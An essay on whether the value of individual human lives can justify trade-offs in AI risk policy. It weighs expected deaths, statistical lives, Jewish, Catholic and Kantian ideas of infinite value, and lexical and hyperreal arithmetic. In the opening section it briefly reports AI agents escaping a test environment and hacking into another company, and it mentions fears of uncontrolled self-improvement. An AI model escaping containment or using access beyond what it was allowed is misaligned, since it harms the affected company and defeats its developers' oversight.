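# Whether the Value of Individual Human Lives Can Justify Trade-offs in AI Risk Policy

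## What is traded against what in AI risk policy?

AI risk policy covers the laws, public spending and company commitments meant to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable current systems, which a few companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Present harms from building or using AI include lost work, harmful working conditions and local pollution. Other harms may or may not happen. An AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, or might escape its developers' control. A government that wants to make either less likely has to spend money, hold something back or forbid something. These measures leave someone worse off, usually well before anyone can tell how real the danger was.

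A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or disables people on a very large scale. Existential risks are the subset that involve human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity would presumably recover from a pandemic that killed 100 million people, but not from one that left too few survivors to rebuild, so only the second would be an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at 1 in 30 over a century, as Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity*. People who argue about AI often switch between catastrophic and existential risk as if they were the same, but a measure that would stop a cyberattack on hospitals may do nothing to prevent extinction.

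### The dispute over pace in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacted into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed people inside the AI companies, and on 28 July more than a thousand of their employees published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI research would soon run largely by itself, with AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control (recursive self-improvement). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they went to the government because a company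 that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's specific charge was that the companies' safety work, which he did not call fake, was inadequate to the pressure of the race. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he feared what the pressure would do later.

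Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own call for a slower pace, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they can. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

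President Trump rejected the AI slowdown that executives had called for two days earlier, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His main reason, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, is that he sees AI as a contest with China. Later that month he brought the companies to the White House to sign a voluntary accord on outside scrutiny, but he did not change his position on pace. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" and said that his government would not allow anything to "stifle" it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

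By the start of December, advocates of a slower pace disagreed about how slow it should be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offered principles for a law, including speed limits on self-improvement, and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that governments should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China.

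### Expected deaths, and whose deaths they are

To weigh a disaster that will probably not happen against a certain loss, people usually use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of one death.

Expected deaths = (1/1,000 × 1,000) + (999/1,000 × 0) = 1

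Measured by expected deaths, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as the certain death of one person, and as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. The three prospects are otherwise very different, since in the first there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies. The calculation assumes that a policymaker should treat the three as equal, which is open to question.

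If we do the same calculation with Hubinger's estimate, a 10 per cent chance that AI kills about 8 billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, and a measure that lowered the chance by one percentage point would prevent 80 million of them. But the 10 per cent is one man's judgement. There is no record of past cases to check it against, and informed people disagree widely. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that an escaped virus worries him far more than an escaped AI. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 would get 800,000 expected deaths. That is still a great many, but it is a thousandth of the first figure, and the entire difference comes from a probability that nobody can measure.

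A statistical life is one fewer death on average across a population, with no way to tell whose death was prevented. Suppose a new safety rule lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people. On average, ten fewer of them will die each year, so the rule saves ten statistical lives a year. An identified life is the life of a particular, known person who is in danger, such as a miner trapped underground.

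Whether the people harmed by a delay can be identified depends on what people know, which can change with time. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. During the research, nobody could have listed the patients who would die because the cure came too late, but afterwards Amodei could name his father as one of them.

People respond far more strongly to one trapped miner than to ten strangers. An essay in Prospect applies this to AI, drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people can produce far more than they can imagine. We can imagine one dead child, but a thousand dead children are a statistic, and we can hardly picture extinction at all. If that is right, the public will take existential risk too lightly. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, points to a bias in the other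 direction. He told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, and that AI is new, poorly understood and outside most people's control. Neither observation measures the risk, but together they are a good reason not to judge its size by the strength of public feeling.

### Money, time and livelihoods

When someone says that a safety measure "costs too much", they may mean that it is too expensive, that it delays benefits or that it eliminates jobs. These are separate trade-offs, and a good answer to one objection can fail to address another.

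**Money against risk to life.** A government can pay people to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, as Britain has done through a state institute since 2023. Suppose, to use invented figures, that such a programme costs $50 million a year and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Expected deaths fall from ten a year to five, so each death prevented costs $10 million. The treasury could spend the same $50 million on ambulances or clean water, so a refusal to spend it on AI safety may show a preference for some statistical lives over others rather than for money over life. A low probability does not rule out such spending either. Broad and Metz report that NASA sees practically no chance of an asteroid threatening humanity's survival this century, yet it runs an Asteroid Threat Assessment Project.

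**Earlier benefits against a greater risk of catastrophe.** Slowing AI development is meant to lower the risk of catastrophe, but it would also delay AI's benefits, the most important of which are medical. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also wants to slow down, so on his own view some people may die waiting. The investor Marc Andreessen has similar hopes but opposes a slowdown, writing in a manifesto quoted by the Prospect essayist, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." This trade involves deaths on both sides, so "profits versus people" misdescribes it. The groups at risk also differ, since a woman of seventy with a cancer that doctors cannot yet treat has a great deal to lose from two years' delay, while a healthy boy of ten has more years to lose in a catastrophe.

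How bad the trade is depends on how much safety a year of delay would produce, and advocates of slowing down disagree about that. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, the wait for new medicines could be several times as long as Amodei has in mind, though this is partly because Lifland wants to reduce the risk further.

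The Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) tries to avoid the trade-off between AI's dangers and its benefits. It argues that the danger comes from AI that builds better AI, while the benefits come from using existing systems. It therefore proposes that companies devote at least three quarters of their computing power to serving users, and that the government direct its AI science programme at cancer. This avoids the trade-off only if existing systems are good enough to cure cancer. If a cure needs a more capable system, building that system brings back the trade-off.

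Restrictions on AI can put a few people out of work in exchange for a smaller risk to everyone. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule under which data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American licence to supply customers there with advanced AI chips. The department aims to keep China and other adversaries away from American computing power. Amodei's reason for supporting chip restrictions on China is closer to safety, since he does not want a slowdown in democratic countries to let Beijing overtake them. Suppose the licence for one planned site in Malaysia never comes, and 400 people who would have built and run it have to look for other work. Those people could be identified by name, but any safety the rule produces is spread so thinly over 8 billion people that none of them would notice it.

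The 400 lose wages and perhaps homes, but ordinarily not their lives. A government can choose to replace lost wages, but it cannot compensate a patient who died before the cure arrived. However, a taxpayer who funds safety testing makes a small payment for a share of the protection, while the electrician in Malaysia loses his job for the same small share. A policy that looks excellent in total can therefore still treat him badly.

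A single measure can involve all three trades. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes Coxon's suggestion that the world might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban would reduce the companies' revenue and the taxes on it, delay any medicines that better models would have led to, and leave construction crews idle, and a promise to retrain the crews would not help the patients who need those medicines.

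### Who carries the risk if nobody acts

A government that lets AI development run at full speed is not neutral, because it leaves in place a risk that falls on particular people. If Hubinger is even roughly right, the risk falls on everyone alive, including billions who own no shares in an AI company and have no vote in the country where the companies are based. The gains go first to investors and customers. This was part of Coxon's complaint when he called Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble" and objected to a company settling the matter internally.

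It does not follow that inaction is as bad as action that does the same amount of harm. Many people think it is worse to impose a loss on someone than to leave a danger in place, and the 400 workers could reasonably say so. The president would add that an American slowdown creates the danger of a Chinese lead. And if Etzioni is right about how far off the danger from AI is, inaction leaves very little risk. But each of these replies needs an argument beyond the fact that no one acted.

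Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks the right response is obvious. In comments reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he describes experts as split between those who give AI a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation and those who say 90 per cent or more. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he writes, it would close immediately. He is surely right about the bridge, and nobody would weigh commuters' time against a risk that large. Yet authorities open other bridges knowing that no structure is perfectly safe, and they do not spend their whole budget on making them safer. Respect for human life seems to rule out some exchanges of risk for benefit but allow others that are routine, and the bridge comparison does not show where the line between them falls.

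When a government spends less on safety than it could, delays a medicine or closes a workplace in order to change everyone's chance of surviving AI, does the value of a life permit the trade, forbid it, or only govern how the government may make it? Many people think a life has infinite value, so no amount of money or convenience could outweigh it. Officials who put a price on small risks of death assume nearly the opposite. The value of a life might instead set no price, but limit whom a government may burden and determine what it owes them afterwards.

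## What does it mean to say that every life has infinite value?

The idea that every life has infinite value has roots in Jewish law, Catholic teaching and the philosophy of Immanuel Kant. Each tradition addressed a different problem, and only some of the people who used such language meant a quantity. Depending on what "infinite" means, the claim forbids either almost any AI policy that puts anyone at risk or very few such policies.

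### A warning to witnesses

The best-known source is the teaching in the Mishnah that whoever saves one life has, as it were, saved a whole world. The Mishnah is a collection of Jewish law that rabbis in Roman Palestine completed around the year 200. The line (Sanhedrin 4:5) comes from a speech that judges gave to witnesses in death penalty trials. In Danby's version, *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), the judges warn against hearsay and then explain that a witness who causes a wrong judgment about money can atone by paying, but if he causes a wrongful execution, the blood of the dead man and of his descendants may cling to him to the end of the world.

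According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.4.5*, a commentary in an online library of Jewish texts, the rabbis noticed that the Hebrew of Genesis uses the plural "bloods" when Cain kills Abel, and took this to mean that Cain had also killed everyone who would have descended from Abel. Adam was the extreme case, since killing him would have ended the human race. On this explanation, a life is worth a world because of the people who may descend from it, and the number of those people could be huge but is finite.

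The judges gave other reasons why God began with a single person. One was peace, because if everyone descends from Adam, nobody can tell a neighbour that his own father was the greater man. Another, which appears in Sefaria's *L'hayyim*, a collection of texts on life and death, is that a human king strikes many coins from one die and they all come out alike, whereas God makes everyone from Adam's mould and no two people are the same. So the speech also claims that people are equal and that no person can replace another, and neither claim requires a life to have infinite value.

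Some versions of the text mention only a life "from Israel", but Sefaria's *The Value of Life* notes that Mishnah manuscripts and the Jerusalem Talmud omit those words. A language column in The Forward, *Faithful or Fraudulent*, defends the narrower wording as natural in its setting, since rabbinic courts had no authority to try non-Jews, but adds that the reasoning from Adam applies to everyone.

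It would be a mistake to read the line as an equation. If one life equalled the whole world, an AI accident that killed one person would be as bad as human extinction, and there would be no special reason to worry about extinction. The rabbis did not conclude that a court may never take a life. In the rest of the speech, which is in the Posen Library's *The Admonition to Witnesses in Capital Cases*, the judges remind reluctant witnesses of the biblical duty to testify and of the proverb that there is rejoicing when the wicked perish.

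Elsewhere in the Mishnah (Makkot 1:10) the rabbis argue about how often a court should execute people. One opinion holds that a court which executes one person in seven years is destructive. Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva say that nobody would ever have been executed if they had been on the court. Simeon ben Gamaliel answers that they would have multiplied the murderers in Israel. He may have been wrong about deterrence, but his argument is familiar in risk policy, where mercy to an identified person can lead to equally real deaths among people nobody can identify in advance.

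### An hour and seventy years

Immanuel Jakobovits, a British chief rabbi and a founder of modern Jewish medical ethics, argued that because life is infinitely valuable, any part of it is infinitely valuable too. Infinity divided by any finite number is still infinity, so an hour of life is worth as much as seventy years. He wanted to protect the dying, and he feared that if a patient's last hour counted for less, everyone's worth would come to depend on health, age or usefulness to others.

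Older law supports him. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, rescuers must dig for anyone who may be alive under it, and the Talmud (the later rabbinic discussion of the Mishnah) applies this even to a victim who has only moments left. But the rule shows only that a short stretch of life outranks the Sabbath, not that it is worth as much as a long one. A rescuer could break the Sabbath for either and still think the loss of the longer one would be worse.

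Jewish law on ransom is hard to reconcile with the idea that every life has infinite value. The Mishnah (Gittin 4:6) forbids communities to buy back captives for more than their value, "for the good order of the world". The Talmud considers whether this is because high ransoms could ruin the community or because they could encourage kidnappers to take more people. Some medieval commentators lifted the limit when the kidnappers threatened to kill the captive, so the rule is weaker evidence where life is at stake. Still, if the aim was to discourage kidnappers, the rabbis were refusing to help a known captive to protect future victims whom nobody could yet identify.

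### Whether numbers count

If every life is infinitely valuable, five lives seem to be worth no more than one. A Jewish legal dispute about surrendering one person to save a group is often cited as proof. In the ancient case, armed men tell a group of travellers to hand over one of them to be killed, or all of them will die. Under the ruling in the Tosefta, a companion to the Mishnah, they should all die rather than hand anyone over. But if the attackers have named the man they want, the group may surrender him, as the people of a besieged town surrendered the rebel Sheba in the Book of Samuel.

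Two third-century rabbis disagreed about the exception. Resh Lakish allowed the surrender only if the named man already deserved death, as Sheba did. Rabbi Yohanan allowed it even if the man was innocent. Maimonides, the medieval codifier, sided with Resh Lakish.

The reason for the ruling is hard to find. In a related case, a man whose governor has ordered him to kill someone or die himself is told that he must not kill, because no one can say that his blood is redder than the other man's. This argument works when one life is weighed against another, but it works less well for the travellers, because the man they refuse to hand over will die with the rest. A medieval critic of Maimonides made this objection, and Joseph Karo replied in the sixteenth century that the prohibition rested on tradition and held even where the argument about redder blood did not apply.

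In the twentieth century Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, considered someone who sees an arrow flying towards a crowd and can deflect it so that it kills one bystander instead. He tentatively suggested that this might be allowed, because deflecting the arrow is an act of rescue, unlike the cruel act of handing a man to his killers. Eliezer Waldenberg, a Jerusalem judge who wrote widely on medical law, would have forbidden it.

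If the Hazon Ish was even possibly right, the number of lives at stake can matter in Jewish law, and the dispute is over what one may do to the person who dies. Even the strict side can hold that a rescuer with one boat should prefer saving five drowning men to saving one. Most AI policy resembles the boat case more than the travellers' case, because a ministry that funds safety tests instead of ambulances does not choose a particular person to be killed.

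### Infinite dignity in Catholic teaching

In November 1980, Pope John Paul II told a group of people with disabilities in Germany that God, by loving each human being, gives each one "infinite dignity". The Vatican's *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration from the Church's doctrinal office, takes its title from that speech, according to USCCB's *Vatican says abortion, surrogacy, war, poverty are attacks on human dignity* (2024), a report from the American bishops' conference. The declaration explains that John Paul II called dignity infinite to show that it goes beyond outward appearances and the particular facts of someone's life. It also repeats Pope Francis's phrase that dignity exists "beyond all circumstances", whatever a person's physical, psychological, social or even moral failings.

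"Infinite" here means something close to "unconditional". A man who loses the use of his legs, his mind, or his good name keeps all his dignity. A health minister therefore must not treat him as worth less than somebody healthier, though this principle doesn't determine how much she should spend on him.

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), brings this tradition to the digital age. Its chapter on safeguarding humanity "at a time of transformation" covers work together with truth and freedom, and discusses both the value of work and unemployment under the dignity of work. Leo XIV dated the encyclical 15 May, the date of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of workers.

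Treating unemployment as a question of dignity changes what a government owes to people who lose their jobs to AI. John Paul II argued in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that work gets its value first from the person who does it, and that work exists for people rather than people for work. If so, compensating people for lost wages makes up for only part of what they lose. A government would have a reason to introduce labour-saving AI more slowly, or to help people into other work, even if faster adoption made the country richer. By the same principle, the low market rate for labelling and filtering AI training data does not excuse careless treatment of the people who do that work.

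This still allows people to weigh one risk to life against another. In May 1980, six months before the Pope spoke of infinite dignity, the same doctrinal office published a declaration on euthanasia. It forbade all deliberate killing of innocent people, but it allowed patients and doctors to stop a treatment if its risks, burdens and cost were out of proportion to the result they could expect. The Catholic claim would therefore rule out killing some people to make AI safer for others, but it would allow a minister to compare the deaths that a delay might cause with the deaths it might prevent.

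### Dignity and price

The philosophical source of this idea is Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant says that everything of value has either a price or a dignity. What has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as a broken cup can be replaced with another cup or with money, but what has dignity has no equivalent. Kant attributes dignity to morality and to human beings insofar as they are capable of it, and he calls it "infinitely far above all price".

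"Every life has infinite value" is a loose summary of Kant's view, because dignity in this sense belongs to persons and he did not think staying alive mattered more than anything else. He told his students that it was better to lose one's life than to keep it by doing wrong.

Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, takes the word "infinitely" seriously. He imagines a film villain who would kill schoolchildren for three hundred dollars. The man would have behaved no better if he had held out for a thousand a head, so his mistake cannot be that he set the price too low. David Velleman's explanation is that we can compare a person's value with other values but shouldn't, because appreciating someone properly means cherishing them without comparing them to anything else. Walden thinks the comparison is impossible.

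His argument has two premises. The first is that no thing is worth more than a person, where a "thing" is anything that has value only because of its relation to persons, such as a muffin, a painting or a medicine. The second is that there is no upper limit on how valuable a thing could be. If a person had some finite value *k*, the second premise would allow a thing worth more than *k*, which contradicts the first premise. So the value of a person is not finite.

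Walden defends the second premise by pointing out that any valuable thing could be improved. A serum that cures one plague would be worth more if it cured two, and still more if there were a dozen doses. Similarly, if *n* people each have an experience worth *t* when they see a painting, the painting is worth *n* × *t*, which exceeds any finite limit if *n* is large enough.

This argument doesn't show that any one person is worth at least as much as the painting. Walden bases the first premise on the principle that a thing cannot be worth more than whatever gives it its value, as a muffin cannot be worth more than the pleasure and nourishment it provides. A crowd of *n* people gives the painting its great value, so the principle shows only that the crowd as a whole is worth at least as much as the painting. A vaccine that would save a million people is also a "thing" in Walden's sense, and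 it would be odd to hold that one person is worth at least as much as the vaccine when the other 999,999 need it.

Walden also gives an example with a single valuer instead of a crowd. Veronica, the only person in her world, keeps raising the value she puts on tea by a quarter, at shorter and shorter intervals, from 1 to 1¼ to 1 9⁄16 and so on past every limit. But he admits that she is eccentric and perhaps irrational, and a critic can deny that tea becomes more valuable because someone keeps insisting that it does.

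Mathematicians compare infinite sizes, so a value could be infinite and still be comparable with others. Walden replies that the value of things could also rise through the larger infinities, which would put the value of persons beyond every size that mathematics can rank. He acknowledges that this might leave some conflicts unresolved, such as one between a duty to one person and a duty to a dozen that could be settled only by comparing the value of the people concerned. He recommends an attitude rather than a rule, something like the awe people feel in front of a mountain. That may be the right way to regard a person, but it will not help a regulator decide whether a company may release a model.

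### What each meaning would forbid

Treating the value of a life as infinite would rule out too much. Every way of running the AI industry puts someone at some risk of death, if only the workers who build data centres. If one death is an infinite loss, no revenue could justify the construction. But stopping the industry might delay a medicine and so lead to a death, which would also be an infinite loss. This problem arises even before we consider probabilities, and whether any calculation can solve it is a separate question.

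Davis (2001), in *Is Life of Infinite Value?*, argues that a minute of life cannot have infinite value because it is worth less than ten years of the same life. No sane patient is indifferent between an operation that gives him ten more years and one that gives him one more minute, though Jakobovits's arithmetic implies that he should be. We can and must compare stretches of life with other goods, such as saving resources for other patients.

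Someone who gives up the claim that life's value is infinite can claim instead that life has lexical priority, which means that any gain in one good outweighs every possible gain in another. Protecting life would then come before any amount of money, convenience or entertainment. Jewish law gives life this kind of priority over the Sabbath, but it requires a person to die rather than commit murder, idolatry or certain sexual offences. Davis's objection does not defeat lexical priority, because ten years of life can count for more than a minute while both outrank any sum of money.

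Lexical priority, which puts saving lives before everything else, would be extremely strict in AI policy. Suppose that delaying a model's release for a year would cost a company $10 billion and lower the chance that the model kills one person by one in a billion. The company would have to wait if the delay harmed nobody's health and nobody would otherwise have spent the money on saving lives. The second condition is hard to meet because money can nearly always save somebody. If $50 million could prevent five expected deaths through safety testing or eight through ambulances, lexical priority would require spending it on ambulances. A government that followed this rule would therefore still have to compare how many lives each option would save.

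Two goods are incommensurable if no common scale measures both, which does not imply that either should take priority. The philosopher Joseph Raz suggested a test. If a legislature thought a safety programme and a new school exactly equal in value, adding a library to the school would make it the better choice. If the legislature could not rank the two, and still could not after the library was added, they would be incommensurable. On this view, an official may not convert deaths, delays and lost jobs into dollars and treat the total as decisive, but may still fund the school instead of the safety programme. Incommensurability therefore does not guarantee that protecting lives will take priority over other uses of public money.

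Walden's version goes further and makes people incomparable even with one another. If that meant eight billion deaths were no worse than one, it would remove the main reason for treating extinction as a special danger. A defender could answer that policymakers can compare losses without ranking the people who suffer them, since we can know that ten deaths are a greater loss than one without deciding what anyone is worth. This answer seems right to me as far as it goes, but it allows most of the comparisons that the theory was supposed to rule out.

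The judges' remark about fathers makes a different claim, that lives are equal and no one's counts for more than anyone else's. A company that accepted this could not release a less thoroughly tested medical chatbot in poorer countries because a death there costs less in compensation. A government could not count deaths from AI abroad for less than deaths at home, although it might still have special duties to its own citizens. But lives could have equal value and still have low value, so a state that neglected everyone's safety equally would not violate this principle. Equality also allows us to count lives. If each life matters as much as any other, that seems to be a reason to save five people rather than one.

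The Catholic declaration and Kant's contrast between dignity and price both fit best with the view that dignity is a status that each person has and that limits what others may do to them. A laboratory that respected this status could not test a dangerous system on people who had not agreed to the danger, however useful the results. A government could not treat a town as an acceptable place for accidents because its residents were poor or old. Officials could still set a safety budget, accept small risks that everyone shares, or wait for better evidence before approving a new medicine. They would have to justify these decisions to the people affected without claiming that those people matter less.

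Someone who holds this view can accept Davis's point about the minute and the ten years, since more life is usually better for the person who has it. Dignity belongs to the person, who has as much of it with a minute left as with ten years. Suppose two patients need a hospital's only ventilator, which would give one of them ten years and the other a few minutes. The doctor may give it to the patient who would gain ten years. She may not take the dying patient's organs before he is dead, or stop treating his pain because he will die soon. The view also preserves what Jakobovits wanted to protect, without relying on his arithmetic. Davis denies that comparing stretches of life must turn life into a commodity.

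A weakness of this reply is that if doctors always favour the patient with more years to gain, old people and people with some disabilities will keep losing out, and they may reasonably suspect that their equal dignity means nothing in practice. The same problem arises between the woman of seventy waiting for a cancer drug and the boy of ten with more years to lose in a catastrophe. Because they have equal status, a government may not treat her as expendable, but that does not determine how many months of delay it can fairly ask her to accept for his sake.

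## Can an infinite value be used to choose between policies?

If "infinite" names a quantity, we should be able to use it in an expected value calculation to find the best policy. Three hypothetical policies can test this. Policy A is certain to save one person. Policy B lowers the chance that AI kills 8 billion people by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Policy C saves the government $1 billion and has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving one person. People who think life is beyond price presumably want C to rank last, though they may disagree about A and B.

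### Infinity times a very small number

The simplest kind of infinity is a single value, ∞, that is larger than every ordinary number. Adding to it changes nothing, so ∞ + 1 = ∞ and ∞ + ∞ = ∞. Multiplying it by a positive probability changes nothing either, however small the probability. If each life is worth ∞, the expected values are:

A: 1 × ∞ = ∞

B: 1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 × ∞ = ∞

C: (1/1,000,000,000 × ∞) + $1 billion = ∞

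All three come out equal. They would still be equal if A saved a thousand workers, or if C's chance of saving anyone fell to one in a trillion.

The problem gets worse if we add up the value of everyone alive instead of the gains from each policy. A world of 8 billion people is worth ∞ both before and after the worker's death, so his death counts as no loss. Durham and Pruss, in *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, point out that a nuclear war with a single survivor would be no loss either. Extinction would be a loss, because nobody would be left, but B still achieves nothing by making it less likely. If B raises the chance of survival from 90 to 90.0001 per cent, the expected value of the future doesn't change, because 0.9 × ∞ and 0.900001 × ∞ both equal ∞.

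Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a rational person should try to believe in God, because any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth more than every finite pleasure. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *f* is whatever finite value a believer's life has if he doesn't, then:

Expected value of wagering for God = (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*) = ∞

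Pascal argues that you should wager for God because doing so has infinite expected value, while wagering against God has only finite expected value. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) grants all of Pascal's premises and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Half of infinity is infinity, so wagering for God only if a coin lands heads is as good as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if your lottery ticket wins. Even going for a beer has infinite expected value, because there is some chance that you will end up a believer. Every action therefore ties for best, which makes reasoning about what to do useless.

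Policy C plays the same role as the beer in the earlier example. Almost anything a government does has some chance of saving a life, so if a life has infinite value, repainting the ministry's corridors would also tie with A and B.

George Schlesinger suggested breaking ties in Pascal's wager by choosing, among options with infinite expected value, the one most likely to win the prize. This resolves the coin and beer examples. Applied to the three policies, the rule selects A because A is certain to save somebody, but it would still select A if B had a 99 per cent chance of saving all 8 billion people.

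### The attraction of a single infinity

Bailey and Rasmussen (2020), in *How Valuable Could a Person Be?*, start from the belief that people are both extremely valuable and equally valuable, and argue that infinite value explains it best. They distinguish final value, which something has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because of what it can do. A lung specialist in a pandemic has far more instrumental value than a toddler. If each had a final value of 100 and the doctor's usefulness added 5, she would be worth 105 overall and the toddler 100. But if each has a final value of ∞, then ∞ + 5 = ∞ and they are equal overall. They also argue that it would be a strange coincidence if everybody had exactly the same finite value, whereas we should expect equality if everybody's value is infinite.

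One could reply that people are equal only in final value, and that it isn't insulting to admit that a lung specialist is more useful than a toddler. The larger problem is that adding the other 7,999 expected lives in policy B to an infinite value leaves it unchanged, just as adding the doctor's extra 5 does.

Durham and Pruss illustrate the problem with two cases. A general can win a just war by bombing either a complex with 10 enemy soldiers in it or one with 10,000. A lifeguard can try to save ten swimmers, with a 99 per cent chance of success, or one swimmer, with a 1 per cent chance. If each person is worth ∞, neither the general nor the lifeguard has any reason to prefer one option to the other. Using the larger infinities of set theory doesn't help, because two or ten thousand copies of such an infinity add up to the same infinity.

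### Lives first, money second

Lexical priority gets rid of ∞ altogether. We describe each policy by a pair of ordinary numbers, the expected number of lives saved and the value of everything else. Then we compare the first numbers, and look at the second only if the first are equal, in the way that a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. Hájek constructs a version of Pascal's wager like this, with "heavenly" value in front of "earthly" value. For the three policies, leaving aside what A and B cost:

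A = (1, 0)

B = (8,000, 0)

C = (0.000000001, $1 billion)

B comes first, A second and C last. C would still be last if it saved a trillion dollars.

This ordering conflicts with the standard theory of expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, we can give every outcome an ordinary number and predict her choices by calculating expected values. She must be able to rank any two gambles, her rankings must not run in circles, and mixing two gambles with the same third one must not reverse their order. The remaining condition is the continuity axiom:

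If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then for some probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, Y is exactly as good as a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Z with probability 1 − *p*.

Let X be staying alive and receiving two dollars, Y staying alive and receiving one dollar, and Z dying. The axiom implies that some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for the extra dollar, but lexical priority implies that no risk is. Suppose a gamble gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. If we write each option as a pair, with the probability of survival first and the expected dollars second, Y is (1, 1) and the gamble is (*p*, 2*p*). Lexical priority compares survival first, so it ranks Y above the gamble whenever *p* is less than 1, even if *p* is 0.999999999. When *p* is 1, there is no risk and the gamble ranks higher because it pays two dollars, so the two options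 are not equally good at any value of *p*.

People who put lives first need not be embarrassed by this. Refusing to gamble your life for a dollar doesn't look irrational until you notice that you would risk your life by crossing a road to save a dollar. Their choices can still be orderly. Durham and Pruss cite Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, which shows that someone who meets the other conditions can rank gambles by lists of numbers instead of single numbers. They only have to give up a single ordinary scale for lives and dollars, which they already wanted to reject.

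### Infinite numbers of different sizes

Durham and Pruss keep infinite value but change the arithmetic. They use the hyperreals, a number system Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. It contains the ordinary numbers, infinite numbers larger than all of them, and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. The rules of school algebra still apply, so if M is infinite, M + 1 is slightly larger than M, 2M is twice as large and M/2 is half as large, though all are infinite. Dividing 1 by M gives an infinitesimal.

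If a life is worth M, the three policies look like this:

A = M

B = 8,000M

C = M/1,000,000,000 + $1 billion

The order is B, A, C again. The general now has a reason to spare the larger complex, and the lifeguard should try to save the ten swimmers, since 9.9M is more than 0.01M.

We can turn any pair of lives and other goods into a hyperreal by multiplying the lives by M and adding the other goods, so we get the same order as before. The two methods differ only if a probability is infinitesimal, as Hájek shows with a related number system. If C's chance of saving someone were 1/M, it would be worth 1/M × M = 1 dollar, and any larger sum would outweigh it. Under lexical priority, no sum of money could outweigh even that chance. But any probability estimate a regulator is likely to see, even one in a billion, is an ordinary number rather than an infinitesimal.

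Whether a value is infinite also depends on the unit. Even a chair has infinite value if we measure it in an infinitesimal fraction of a dollar. Durham and Pruss propose using ordinary events as units, such as having lunch, talking to a friend or spraining an ankle, and claim that a person is worth more than any finite number of these. Pruss (2021), in *What does it mean for persons to have infinite value?*, had already suggested treating comparisons of value as more basic than numbers, partly because numbers hide incommensurability. The choice of M is arbitrary, since 3M or M + 5 would put A, B and C in the same order.

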